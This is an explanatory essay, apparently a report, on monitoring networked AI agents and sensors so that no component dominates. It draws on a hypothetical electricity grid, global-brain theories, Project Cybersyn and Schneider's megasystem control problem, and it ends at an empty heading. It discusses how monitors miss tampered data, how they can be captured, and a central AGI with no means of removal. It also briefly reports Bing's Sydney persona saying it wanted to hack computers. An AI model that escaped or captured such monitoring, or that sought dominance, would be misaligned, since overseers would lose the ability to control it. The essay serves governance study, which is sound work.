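# Monitoring networked AI and sensor systems so that no single component dominates

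## What a monitoring layer is and what it would watch

A monitoring layer consists of people, institutions or software that observe many connected AI systems and sensors as a whole, and that may also judge what they observe and intervene. Writers on AI governance propose such layers because AI systems with different owners have begun to exchange messages, buy services from one another and act on the same measurements. Each owner can supervise its own systems, but nobody supervises them all, and one part could in principle gain control of the rest. Some of these writers start from the idea of a global brain, in which the world's connected people and machines form one information-processing system comparable to a brain. The practical problem does not depend on that idea.

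### Agents, sensors and a shared grid

*A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) follows a standard textbook and defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, which would include a thermostat. The agents that AI governance is now concerned with mostly run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a program becomes an agent when surrounding software runs it in a loop. The model writes a plan, the software carries out the next step with the agent's tools and returns the result to the model as new input, and the loop starts again. Reid and colleagues point out that "plan" here describes a kind of output and does not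 imply humanlike thought.

What an agent can do depends on its tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by sending an email or steering a drone. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of total use, as estimated from downloads. Downloads do not show whether an agent called the tool, and about nine in ten concerned software development. The figures are therefore decent evidence that agents are moving from reading to acting, but weak evidence about their use in settings such as power stations.

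A sensor network is a set of measuring devices, such as electricity meters, weather stations or traffic cameras, that send their readings to a common destination. Sensors don't make decisions, but an agent that relies on a sensor feed inherits its errors, and agents that share a feed inherit the same errors at the same time.

An electricity grid is a good running example because it has both AI agents and sensors. Three companies, A, B and C, each own power stations and large batteries, and each uses an AI agent to run them minute by minute. The agents dispatch electricity, which means they decide which plant or battery supplies how much power, and when. Supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. If the two drift too far apart, protective equipment starts to disconnect plants or customers. The companies serve the same customers over the same transmission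 lines, and each line has a limit to the power it can safely carry.

All three agents read the same two sensor feeds. Load sensors measure how much electricity customers are using. Weather sensors measure wind, sunshine and temperature, which an agent can use to estimate wind and solar output and demand for heating and cooling. Each agent makes a forecast from these readings and offers electricity at a price on a shared trading platform. A grid operator, independent of the three companies, accepts offers, keeps the register of agents permitted to trade, and gives orders to plants when the balance of supply and demand is at risk.

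The three-company grid is hypothetical but not far-fetched, and part of it already exists. Reid and colleagues mention Tesla's Autobidder, which bids autonomously into the electricity market for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. Their case of several grid-management agents that overdraw one transmission line is hypothetical. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, but they expected such groups to spread to energy management and transport networks "in the near future".

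Now suppose a faulty weather station reports that the wind is dying. Each agent forecasts an evening shortage and keeps its batteries full to sell later at a better price. Together they withhold so much power from the afternoon market that a shortage arises hours early, on a day with plenty of wind. No owner wanted this, and reviewing any single agent's records would reveal no fault, because each decision was sensible given the information available.

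A collective system consists of many separately built AI systems, sensors and people whose interactions produce results that none of them produces alone. The grid, with its three agents, its sensors and its human staff, is one example. A component of a collective system can be one company's agents, a sensor network or a shared register. The term is broader than "multi-agent system", which Reid and colleagues use for two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge.

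Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent where only two or three sellers competed, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. That software was simpler than today's agents, but the result suggests that important behaviour can arise entirely from interactions between components, so inspecting each one separately would miss it. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that three perfectly aligned agents, each pursuing what its owner intends, can still end up in conflict if their owners' interests diverge.

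### Where agents of different owners meet

Components interact through a substrate, the shared infrastructure of registries, marketplaces, reputation scores and sensor feeds. On the example grid, the substrate includes the trading platform, the operator's register and the two sensor feeds. Elsewhere, companies are still building this infrastructure, much of it begun in the last two years.

The most widely used piece is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and use tools and data sources. A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers contact between agents. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up a customer's account history through MCP. If the customer is owed money, the agent uses A2A to pass the matter to a second agent, which handles billing and may grant refunds. The support agent finds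 the billing agent through an "Agent Card", a short machine-readable description of what an agent can do and where to reach it. Under A2A, each agent shares only the context the other needs and keeps its memory, tools and internal state private. This helps protect trade secrets, but it also means that someone watching the exchange sees a request and an answer and little of what led to either.

Payment systems are another meeting point. Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they may transact on its network, according to *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026). The article, from January 2026, also cited the research firm Forrester's view that payments which agents start and complete by themselves did not yet exist. By August, Reid and colleagues described a service in production in Australia that lets bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases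 for them. The two accounts are compatible because a person still gives the authority, but people now do less of the transaction.

A single agent can combine data feeds, payments and reputation. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) describes a trading agent that retrieves live market data, trades on it, pays the data providers, and displays an identity and a reputation that other agents can check before dealing with it. A single provider can also run several parts of the infrastructure that agents use. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines the Agentverse platform, which combines a registry of agents, mailboxes for their messages and a payment protocol. The operator of such a platform can see far more of the traffic than the owner of any agent on it.

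Competitors are meanwhile agreeing on more common rules. Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are among the companies behind a planned open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). A later PYMNTS report, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026), describes AI rivals working together on protocols that let agents communicate.

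Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that they had plenty of agents but seldom connected them on purpose. Most agents either did internal work that a person or a test could check, or dealt with customers under tight restrictions. Connections were forming in other ways, for instance when a customer sent their own agent to a service designed for humans.

### Where an owner's oversight ends

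The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published Reid and colleagues' framework in August 2026 for the country's industry department. The framework sorts deployments of agents into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and controls the substrate. If Company A owned every plant on the grid, it could read all the records, change any agent's permissions and switch any agent off. Its oversight could still fail, most obviously because agents act faster than people can review their actions.

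Federated governance begins when several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common international framework. The example grid belongs in this tier because Companies A, B and C all accept the operator's market rules and each governs its own agent. Company A cannot inspect B's agent, and the two companies' records are not linked unless someone has arranged it. Reid and colleagues call the result a population-scale monitoring gap, in which an organisation may have full visibility into its own agents but be unable to observe the wider pattern they are part of. In the episode with the faulty weather station, Company A can see that its own batteries are waiting for the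 evening, but not that everyone else's are too.

An owner's oversight therefore stops at the company boundary. Monitoring can continue beyond it if the shared rules require participants to hand over their monitoring data and give the operator the means to combine the data.

Open environments have no such rules and no central authority to write them. Agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, and common standards bind only those who adopt them. Even the number of parties can be hard to establish. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The lack of a platform between participants is a more basic obstacle to monitoring the whole population than secrecy,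 because by default there is no operator to do the monitoring and no point from which to observe everyone.

A single outside connection can also move a system from one tier to another, because the weakest common governance sets the tier. For example, B's agent might start to consult a free forecasting tool that it found in a public directory. The market rules still bind B, but the tool's author never signed them, and an error or a malicious change in the tool now reaches the grid through B's offers. A monitor would have to follow the connections to detect this, since an inventory of the companies that signed the rules would not reveal it.

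### The powers of a monitor

Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping enough visibility over agents' activity that the responsible people can interpret it and intervene. For a monitoring layer it helps to treat these as separate powers:

- To observe is to obtain records of what the components do and of what passes between them.
- To judge is to compare those records with some standard and reach a finding, for example that an agent has broken a rule or that a feed is unreliable.
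- To intervene is to change what components can do, by slowing an agent, withdrawing its permission to trade or cutting it off.

A monitoring layer must be able to observe. It may also have one or both of the other two powers, and familiar institutions differ a good deal in which of these they have.

A national weather service observes on a huge scale. Its storm warnings are a limited kind of judgement, about the weather rather than anyone's conduct, and it leaves the response to others. An auditor sees much less, mainly one client's records for a past period. The auditor's main power is to judge whether the accounts meet the standard. An auditor who finds that they don't can refuse to give a clean opinion, which may alarm lenders and regulators, but cannot rewrite the accounts or close the company. A grid operator observes, judges and intervenes. It measures the grid continuously, compares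 the measurements with safety limits, and can order a plant to change its output or disconnect customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

Software can also hold the powers, which makes it easy to overlook who is judging. A circuit breaker, in the sense borrowed from stock exchanges, is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. Someone makes the judgement beforehand, by choosing the quantity and the limit, and nobody deliberates when the halt occurs.

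So far, work on AI agents has made the most progress on observation. Stein collected data on tools for financial transactions in a trial monitoring project with the UK government's financial authorities, and argues that regulators could watch the tools agents use as well as the text models produce. This kind of survey can show a regulator that many agents are gaining the means to move money, but it doesn't stop any transactions.

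The operator already serves as the example grid's monitoring layer for the flow of electricity. Its instruments measure power, and its rules concern balance and line limits. But a grid can stay within every limit while one company gains control over what the others do. Suppose that Company A buys the firm that runs the weather sensors. Prices look normal and no line overheats, yet B and C now plan their days on readings that A can delay or alter. If A can use this position to settle outcomes for the whole grid against the wishes of the others, and keeps that ability over time, it has achieved dominance. To catch this, a monitor would have to watch the agents' offers and the connections between them. It would also have to watch the substrate: who owns each feed, who can edit the register, and whether some agents are gaining influence over the shared infrastructure in a way that reinforces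 itself. Reid and colleagues call this last process substrate capture.

Whether such a monitor is worth building depends on whether it can prevent dominance and on what stops it from becoming dominant or being captured itself. A monitor that only observes might publish the news of A's purchase and rely on B, C or a regulator to react. One that can also judge and intervene might force A to give up the sensors or suspend its agent, if it recognises the danger in time. But an institution that can cut any of the three companies off from the grid has a power over the system that no company has. The monitor is also vulnerable to what it watches. Reid and colleagues list among their risk factors that agents can attack or capture the infrastructure used to verify them. If the monitor takes its weather data from A's sensors, A already influences what the monitor can find out about A.

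## The global brain analogy and what it implies about control

People who picture the world as one brain disagree about whether anything in it is in charge. Those who think a brain has a control centre tend to picture one in a collective system too, while those who think it has none may conclude that no component could ever take over and see little need for a monitor.

The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982, and the philosopher Susan Schneider has since applied the idea to interconnected AI services, but its roots are much older. According to Heylighen's historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that society was an organism but made an exception for the mind. He held that consciousness is concentrated in a small part of a higher animal's body but spread among all the members of a society. His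 comparison therefore doesn't extend to the mind, which is where one would look for a controller.

### What is supposed to hold the whole together

In *World Brain*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1938) argued that the statesmen who made peace in 1919 had used only a fraction of the political and economic wisdom then available, because nobody had assembled it. He proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia. Universities and research institutes everywhere would supply material, editorial boards would select and reconcile it, and schools, newspapers and ministries would work from the result. Wells thought people with a common account of the facts would have less to fight about, so the encyclopaedia would "hold the world together mentally".

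Wells valued experts because each knew something different, but he did not want them to govern. He thought twelve specialists in a burning hotel would do no better than twelve clerks off the morning train. Yet he expected the institution that combined the experts' knowledge to be a world monopoly with its own revenue and "the dominant factor in directing the growth of a new world". He also saw that this power would make it worth capturing. Propagandists would try to buy it, early promoters might come to treat it as their property, and a hasty consolidation of the universities could produce a "knowledge dictatorship".

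He offered mainly vigilance against these dangers. His scheme also had a physical safeguard, since microfilm would allow identical copies in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa, and the organisation could "centralise mentally but perhaps not physically". Copies protect an archive from bombs but not from a biased editor, whose bias is in every copy. A monitoring layer that runs on a thousand servers under one rulebook would have the same weakness.

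The biologist Gregory Stock saw technology as the bond. His book *Metaman* (1993) describes people and machines merging into a global superorganism, an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. Heylighen notes that Stock compared the spread of railways and communication networks with the growth of arteries and nerves. People can be connected in this way without agreeing about anything, as long as they come to depend on the same networks. Reviewers complained that Stock had collected examples in his favour and neglected the forces that pull societies apart, and one pointed to the wars in Yugoslavia.

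### Control without a controller

Heylighen's own theory relies on feedback. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) observes that control in cybernetics is a loop, although most people picture a ruler when they hear the word. The system perceives its situation, compares it with a goal, acts to reduce the difference and then perceives the result. For example, when people get cold, they shiver until their temperature recovers. The loop must amplify small deviations into comparatively large corrections, or outside disturbances will determine the outcome. The loop does not have to be located in any particular part of the system.

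Heylighen's main example is the market, and the three-company grid shows how it works. When demand rises in the evening, the price on the trading platform rises too. Companies A, B and C respond by selling power from their batteries, which brings the price down again. The price acts as the sensor and the companies' sales as the correction. Together they keep supply close to demand, although none of the companies is trying to.

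He also argues against putting a controller above such a system. Under the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller can fully control something only if its own behaviour has at least as much variety as the thing it controls. A centre that tried to direct every part of a society would have to be as complex as all the parts combined. It should therefore delegate, and check only whether each part does its job. A hospital's managers, for example, need to know that the rooms are clean but can leave the method to the cleaning firm.

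This is good advice for a monitor with limited capacity, but it can miss dominance. If Company A owned the weather sensors and altered the readings, its plants could still deliver all the power they promised, and a monitor that checked only results would not detect the tampering.

In reply to the charge that a superorganism would be totalitarian, Heylighen argues that the more organisations depend on each other, the harder it is for any one of them to dominate the rest. He thinks those who stand to lose from this integration are people like dictators and robber barons. Following the computer scientist and dissident Valentin Turchin, he also says that the Soviet economy was nothing like an organism because it lacked feedback and planners issued commands with little regard for their effects.

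But the argument about domination works only if dependence is mutual. The same paper predicts that falling transport and transaction costs will leave fewer providers of many goods, and in some sectors, such as computer operating systems, perhaps a global monopoly. A firm that everyone needs, but that doesn't need any particular customer, gains power as integration deepens. Decision-making software raises a similar problem. Heylighen expects the network to determine what is valuable using methods like PageRank, the Google algorithm that ranks a web page higher when other highly ranked pages link to it. Millions of authors supply the links, but one company runs the calculation and can change it, so control can still be concentrated in the procedure's owner even when many people provide the inputs and share some of that control.

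Heylighen still sees a role for some central control. Markets produce speculative bubbles and ignore pollution, and replacing individual buyers and sellers won't fix that, so he argues that a government has to constrain the whole market from outside. He adds that a separate controller is easier to inspect and improve than control spread throughout the system. For example, voters can replace a government that performs badly, but not the global market. This argument supports a monitoring layer better than the brain analogy does, but only if others can replace the monitor in practice.

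His later work is more utopian. In *Return to Eden? Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) argues that superhuman intelligence will be distributed across all people and their artefacts rather than reside in a single AI system, and that within a few decades it could solve practically all of humanity's problems. He calls this scenario "fundamentally optimistic". The most important dangers he names are failures that cascade through an over-connected network, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the decay of human abilities, and a conservative backlash. He does not include a takeover by one component among them.

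One of Heylighen's precautions is a "global immune system". In his earlier 2007 paper, he had used the same comparison for the police, courts and army, which deal with outside attackers and with members who stop obeying the rules. He noted that a body's immune system is spread throughout the organism rather than being a single organ. So even his leaderless global brain includes something that monitors its members, and it is modeled on the immune system rather than the brain.

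### An AI at the centre

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and AI researcher who founded a discussion group on the global brain with Heylighen in 1996, proposed a different arrangement based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's or greater. *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), an abstract published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, describes an AGI, or a community of them, that would study the content and activity of the Internet and serve as the "central conscious theater" of the global brain. The global brain would become more unified and pursue explicit goals. The AGI would become more intelligent through its exchanges with people and software, and eventually it might serve as a "global AI nanny" that helps society monitor itself.

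The proposal addresses a weakness of distributed control. A market, for example, reacts to whatever affects prices but cannot prepare for a danger that prices don't reflect. A central AI could notice such a danger and direct attention to it.

In Heylighen's model, goals emerge from what everyone demands, whereas a system with a centre needs somebody to set explicit goals, or leaves the centre to do it. The AGI would also see more than any other component, its conclusions would guide the others, and it would grow more capable through the exchange. This would not amount to dominance if the others approved of everything it did and could remove it once they stopped approving. But the design gives one component most of what it would need to become dominant, and the abstract contains no mechanism for removing it, only a remark that the caveats of the nanny role are as clear as the benefits.

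### Minsky's B-brain and Beer's viable system

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a much more modest monitor in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He imagined a brain divided into two parts. The A-brain is connected to the outside world through the senses and muscles, while the B-brain receives inputs only from the A-brain and sends outputs only to it. If A keeps repeating itself, B can make it try something else. If A is lost in details, B can push it towards a broader view. B can do this without understanding A's task, much as a management consultant can see that a client is working badly without knowing the client's trade.

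A B-brain for the grid would read the agents' messages and offers but have no weather data. It could detect that all three agents had begun to hold back power at the same moment, but not whether they were right to do so, because a real drop in the wind and a faulty weather station would produce the same pattern of offers. To distinguish the two, the monitor would need its own weather data. Minsky's design is more useful for finding disorder in how a system works than for detecting that a system is working smoothly on false information.

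Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, did connect his monitor to the outside world. *Brain of the Firm* (1972) takes the human nervous system as a model for organisations and sets out what became known as the viable system model. It has five functions, which Beer thought any organisation needed in order to survive:

- System One consists of the units that do the work, such as the factories of an industrial group.
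- System Two coordinates these units and damps the swings that arise when each reacts to the others.
- System Three runs the whole from day to day, allocates resources and holds the units to account.
- System Four looks outward and ahead, at the environment and the future.
- System Five sets policy, and settles conflicts between the present needs that concern System Three and the future needs that concern System Four.

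The model is recursive because each unit in System One is itself a viable system with its own five functions. Beer accepted Ashby's law and concluded that the upper levels should receive very little information about what happens below. Each unit handles its own ordinary problems. If it can't cope, an "algedonic" signal (from the Greek words for pain and pleasure) goes to the levels above, bypassing the usual channels. The design has a centre, but Beer wanted to leave the parts as much freedom as the cohesion of the whole allowed.

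### Project Cybersyn

Beer soon had a chance to try this on a national scale. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a senior official at Chile's state development corporation, asked him to help manage the many companies that Salvador Allende's socialist government was bringing under state control. The historian Eden Medina reconstructed the history of the resulting project, Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

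The team planned a system with four parts. A network of telex machines, which send typed messages over lines similar to telephone lines, linked state enterprises to Santiago. A statistical program called Cyberstride checked production figures for unusual changes. An economic simulator was meant to let officials try out policies, and they were to discuss the results in a futuristic operations room with seven swivel chairs. Following Beer's principle, the program was supposed to warn the affected enterprise first and alert the level above only if the enterprise failed to correct the problem within a set time.

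In October 1972 truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Food and fuel ran short. The government used the telex network to find out where supplies were, which roads were open and which trucks were still running. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day, and Medina judges that it helped the government survive the strike. The political settlement also mattered. Allende brought military officers into his cabinet shortly before the strike ended.

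Telex machines and the people who used them did well during the strike, but it hardly tested Cybersyn's more ambitious parts, because the operations room was not yet finished and the statistical program played no significant role. The episode is therefore decent evidence that fast communication helps in an emergency, but it provides almost no evidence that a central monitor can run an economy well.

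When the British press reported the project in January 1973, critics in Chile and abroad described it as a computer that would run the country from one room. Beer protested that he had designed the system to protect the autonomy of factories and to let workers help manage them. His description of the design was fair, but Medina reports that in practice engineers often dealt with managers and passed over the workers.

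A stronger criticism than the one about computers was that the government owned the system and could shorten or abolish the delay before an alert went to a higher level. Within a year or so of being installed to report on production, the network had already become a means of command in the government's fight with political opponents during the strike. Even someone who thinks the government was right to use it that way can see why those opponents would not trust Beer's safeguards. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, so nobody found out whether the autonomy would have lasted.

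### Whether a brain has a central monitor

Both Goertzel's theatre and the fears about Cybersyn assume that a brain has a place from which something oversees the rest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that there is no place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer to see.

The older argument behind this is the homunculus regress ("homunculus" is Latin for "little man"). Suppose someone explains sight by saying that a picture forms in the brain and a little man inside looks at it. They must then explain how the little man sees. If he sees because a smaller man looks at a picture in his head, the same question arises about the smaller man, and seeing is never explained. Control raises the same problem. If a brain acts sensibly because an inner supervisor makes sensible decisions, we still have to explain how the supervisor makes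 them.

The regress stops if the inner agent has an easier job than the whole. Dennett had earlier suggested that one can divide a mind into parts, and those into simpler parts, until each part's job is so simple that a machine could do it. The B-brain meets this condition because it takes less intelligence to notice that someone is repeating the same steps without progress than to solve their problem.

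Real brains seem to contain monitors of this limited sort. In 2001, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects conflict between competing responses, such as when a person has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. Its signal then prompts other regions to focus attention more tightly. Researchers still argue about what this region computes, but the proposed mechanism doesn't require a supervisor that understands everything the brain is doing.

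Even the theatre metaphor for consciousness does not require a single spectator. In the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the best-known theory of consciousness to use the metaphor, many specialised processes compete for a central stage, and whatever wins is broadcast to an audience of other specialised processes. An AGI that interprets the whole Internet and pursues explicit goals would do far more than provide a stage.

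Nobody can defend a central monitor for AI systems by saying that brains have one. Such a monitor may still be possible, since engineers can build things that brains lack. But the regress also arises in practice. If the components need watching because they are capable enough to take over, then an equally capable monitor needs watching for the same reason, and so does the next one above it. A monitor with a narrow job, such as checking one limit on one power line, is much easier for people to verify.

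### Cells share a fate, companies do not

Even if the neuroscience were more favourable, the analogy would face a further objection, because a body's cells share an interest in its survival in a way that companies and states do not share interests. Nearly all of the cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. A liver cell can't move to another body, and it dies if its own body dies. Evolution has therefore favoured cells that serve the whole body, and cancer occurs when that arrangement fails. On the grid, by contrast, Company B might profit from Company C's bankruptcy.

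The comparison with a body has also been used to discourage rebellion. When Rome's plebeians rebelled, the consul Menenius Agrippa told them that the hands should not rise against the other organs, since the whole body would perish. His argument assumed that the plebeians shared a common fate with the rest of Rome, which they had reason to doubt. Heylighen mentions the story to explain why many sociologists distrust the analogy.

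Heylighen concedes in his review that humanity cannot yet count as a superorganism. Competing individuals rarely become a cooperative whole, because free riders can exploit the others by taking the benefits without contributing. In the 2007 paper, Heylighen compared human society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also survive alone.

The best reply is that a shared fate comes in degrees and can grow. A blackout would hurt all three companies, and a country that cuts itself off from the world economy loses goods, knowledge and technology. Heylighen also describes two ways to restrain those who would still rather cheat. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that close communication creates pressure to conform. A free rider is usually a minority of one, so the majority can impose its rules, and groups whose rules encourage cooperation outcompete other groups. The second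 way comes from the evolutionary theorist John Stewart, who starts from a warlord who seizes a community to exploit it. Rival warlords will push him aside if his community is weak, so it is in his interest to suppress theft and build institutions that help his subjects prosper.

This argument convincingly answers the claim that rivals can never form a cooperative whole, since people have built towns and states in something like this way. It is much less reassuring about dominance, because both mechanisms depend on competition between groups, and a system that covers the whole world has no rival group. The warlord governs well because he fears other warlords, and that fear ends when he has conquered them all. Stewart's account also begins with one component taking control, and everyone else benefits afterwards. Conformist pressure works best on a cheat whom the others can do without, so it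 would do little against a company that supplies everyone's weather data.

How far the analogy holds therefore depends on which losses the components share. A, B and C all have a reason to support a monitor that prevents blackouts, and probably to send it accurate readings. But A has no such reason to cooperate with a monitor that checks for signs that A is gaining control over the others.

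## Schneider's Global Brain Argument and the megasystem control problem

Earlier writers on the global brain mostly welcomed it, and Heylighen describes it as a network that no individual, organisation or machine controls. Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind at Florida Atlantic University, thinks a company or government might well control one. She sees danger both in such control and in a global brain that has escaped everyone's control. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) argues that people are becoming parts of such a system as large language models (LLMs) spread through the internet. She also describes a control problem that would remain even if this argument failed, because the problem requires only that AI services with different owners affect one another.

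### The argument, premise by premise

The Global Brain Argument has four premises:

- AI keeps improving until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system.
- One or more hyperintelligent systems form a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes, or works with, the leading apps and search engines.
- People become "dynamical nodes" of the global brain by connecting to it.
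- If all of this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

If these premises are true, connected people are part of a global brain. Any dispute therefore has to be about whether the premises are true, which depends heavily on Schneider's definitions.

Schneider calls a system hyperintelligent if it is either superintelligent or a savant. A superintelligent system, which remains hypothetical, would outdo humans at everything. A savant system far exceeds people in some ways and falls well short of them in others. She considers today's chatbots savants. They can write ten pages in seconds on almost any subject, but they also invent facts, flatter their users, repeat the biases in their training data and occasionally behave erratically. The first premise is therefore already true on her account.

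Schneider doubts that AI will ever exactly match the whole range of normal human abilities, since no company would weaken a system's superhuman skills just to make it more like a person. Many writers expect AI to reach that milestone before it becomes superintelligent, but anyone who waits for it may overlook the systems that already exist. This warning is sensible, but the bar for hyperintelligence is so low that the first premise establishes little, and the argument depends mostly on the second.

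For the second premise, Schneider gives a working definition of a global brain as a system that draws on a significant amount of internet content and has many of the human brain's abilities, such as attention, memory and prediction. Its nodes include data centres, sensors and human users. It is also a complex adaptive system, meaning its parts learn and adjust to one another without a central plan, as in an economy or a flock of birds.

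The behaviour of such a system is weakly emergent. It arises from the parts, but someone who knew only the principles that govern the parts would not expect it. The afternoon shortage on the three-company grid is an example. An engineer could reconstruct it afterwards from the agents' records, but nobody would have predicted it from the instructions of Company A's agent alone. Schneider adds that the parts lose some of their freedom when they form a larger whole, an effect called dissolvence. A cell in an animal's body, for example, can do less than a cell living alone. If she is right, the companies on a grid could lose much of their freedom without any one of them having taken it, and a monitor that looked only for a company taking control would miss the loss.

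The definition's last condition concerns control. Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it, and autonomous, or "agential", if it sets goals and pursues them independently, perhaps against its owners' wishes. An agential system in her sense can act without continuous human direction, but it need not have beliefs, desires or free will. A global brain could also be a mixture of the two, for instance if an organisation usually controlled it but some of its parts acted alone. An organisation might also lose control of a system that it controlled at first.

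Schneider's main example of a possible global brain is Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google handles about 92 per cent of searches, and its email, maps, documents and translation services share data and AI models. An employee whose office edits everything in Google Docs can't easily opt out. Companies have a commercial reason to connect their services more closely, and governments have a similar reason to connect cameras, sensors and databases. This is good evidence that integration will continue within large organisations, but weaker evidence that the result will meet the whole definition of a global brain, because she does not measure how closely any of these services are connected.

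The third premise concerns nodes. A node is anything that supplies readings to the system or performs some of its computation. A U-node only sends information, like a humidity detector or a fixed camera pointed at a beach. A dynamical node, or d-node, also receives information and responds to it. On the example grid, the weather station is a U-node and each company's agent is a d-node. A household is a U-node if its meter only reports how much power it uses, but it becomes a d-node if the family sees the evening price and decides to run the washing machine later.

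Brain implants could make people into d-nodes, but Schneider thinks they may never spread beyond medical use, and her argument doesn't depend on them. Social media already provides the two-way connection. A platform records what users look at, changes what it shows them and records how they respond, so she considers the third premise true today. But the evidence shows only that people are d-nodes of particular platforms. They can be d-nodes of a global brain only if one exists.

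The fourth premise is close to true by definition, since Schneider counts human users among the global brain's nodes, so the conclusion is modest. A person might be part of the global brain in much the same sense as a data centre is. Schneider does not claim that people will merge their minds or that a global brain would be conscious, and she does not think that connecting through a laptop extends a person's mind into the network.

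The argument depends on the second premise, which Schneider admits she can't establish. One obstacle is that governments may secretly run what she calls shadow megasystems, which combine data from public AI services with secret sources. Outsiders can't tell how capable or how closely connected these are. She finished the article in January 2025 and expects the premise to become true within five to ten years, or by sometime between 2030 and 2035, if current trends continue. This forecast is best read as an informed guess, and it will be hard to check even then because the definition sets no threshold for "significant" internet content or for "many" of the brain's abilities.

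### Products with owners, systems without them

Schneider uses "AI megasystem" to mean a system of interconnected AI services. A proprietary megasystem belongs to one company, and Alphabet's services might become one. A hybrid megasystem forms when the services of several companies interact, whether the companies cooperate or compete, and it can arise without anyone deciding to build it.

The traditional control problem in AI safety concerns a single system that becomes so much more intelligent than people that they can't control it. In a 2023 article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Schneider and Kyle Kilian described what they called the megasystem control problem. Different organisations build the parts of the AI ecosystem, and each tries to make its own product behave well. Nobody does the same for the system the products form together, and users who try to subvert the products make that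 system's behaviour even harder to predict.

Developers have methods that work on a single product. When Microsoft gave a limited group early access to its Bing chatbot in February 2023, the chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney, which told a reporter it wanted to hack into computers. Microsoft could respond by changing the chatbot. But if a problem comes from how a Microsoft product, a Google product and a thousand smaller agents respond to one another, correcting one of them may change little. Schneider compares this to studying a single bird to explain a flock. One company's safety measures could even work against another's.

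Schneider says that no company or government has the authority or the capacity to control a hybrid megasystem. Lack of authority and lack of capacity are separate problems. Company A has no authority to give orders to B's agent, even if it knows exactly what is wrong. A regulator might have the authority to suspend all three agents but lack the capacity to work out which of their interactions caused a shortage, since the interactions involve far more data and computing power than any one product does.

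The lack of authority is easier to remedy than the lack of understanding. Schneider's claim is too strong for systems under federated governance, such as the example grid with its operator, but it fits the open internet. A treaty or a law could create the authority there too, although countries that distrust each other would have to agree on who holds it. A regulator would also need to understand the system to use that authority well, and no law can provide that understanding.

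Schneider's evidence that megasystems will behave in surprising ways is suggestive at best. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world and began stockpiling objects to gain an advantage. She treats this as a sign of power-seeking, and points out that competition on the internet is far more complicated than a game. But controlling the objects helped in this game, so it isn't very surprising that the agents learned to do it. The result shows that interaction can produce tactics nobody programmed, but not that separately owned commercial agents would form alliances.

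### Where a megasystem begins and ends

Schneider also describes a "network identification problem", in which neither ordinary users nor specialists can easily tell where a megasystem begins and ends. A single app can feed several AI networks that each use the data differently. The networks therefore overlap, and an app at the edge of one may be central to another. Some participants may also be hidden, for instance if an intelligence service secretly draws on a public platform. People may not know which systems they are nodes in, or even how many.

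This is a serious problem for any monitor that needs a boundary. Suppose Company A supplies 30 per cent of the grid's power, and the monitor covers every agent on the operator's register. It detects three competitors of similar size, A, B and C. But B and C both buy their forecasts from an outside service that isn't on the register, and A has quietly acquired it. A monitor that included the service would show that A influences every offer on the market. A looks harmless or very powerful depending on the monitor's boundary, and the monitor has no independent way of determining which boundary is right.

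Intervention also depends on the boundary. If airlines and hospitals use the same forecasting service as the grid, disconnecting it to protect the grid could disrupt systems that the monitor has never covered.

The problem doesn't prevent every kind of monitoring. An instrument that checks whether one transmission line is overheating needs data only about that line. Accountants and competition authorities work with boundaries they know are imperfect, and redraw them when they discover a new subsidiary or a rival product. The difficulty grows as the question gets broader, and someone who asks whether one component controls the whole system needs some idea of what that system includes.

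### A sensor system with two uses

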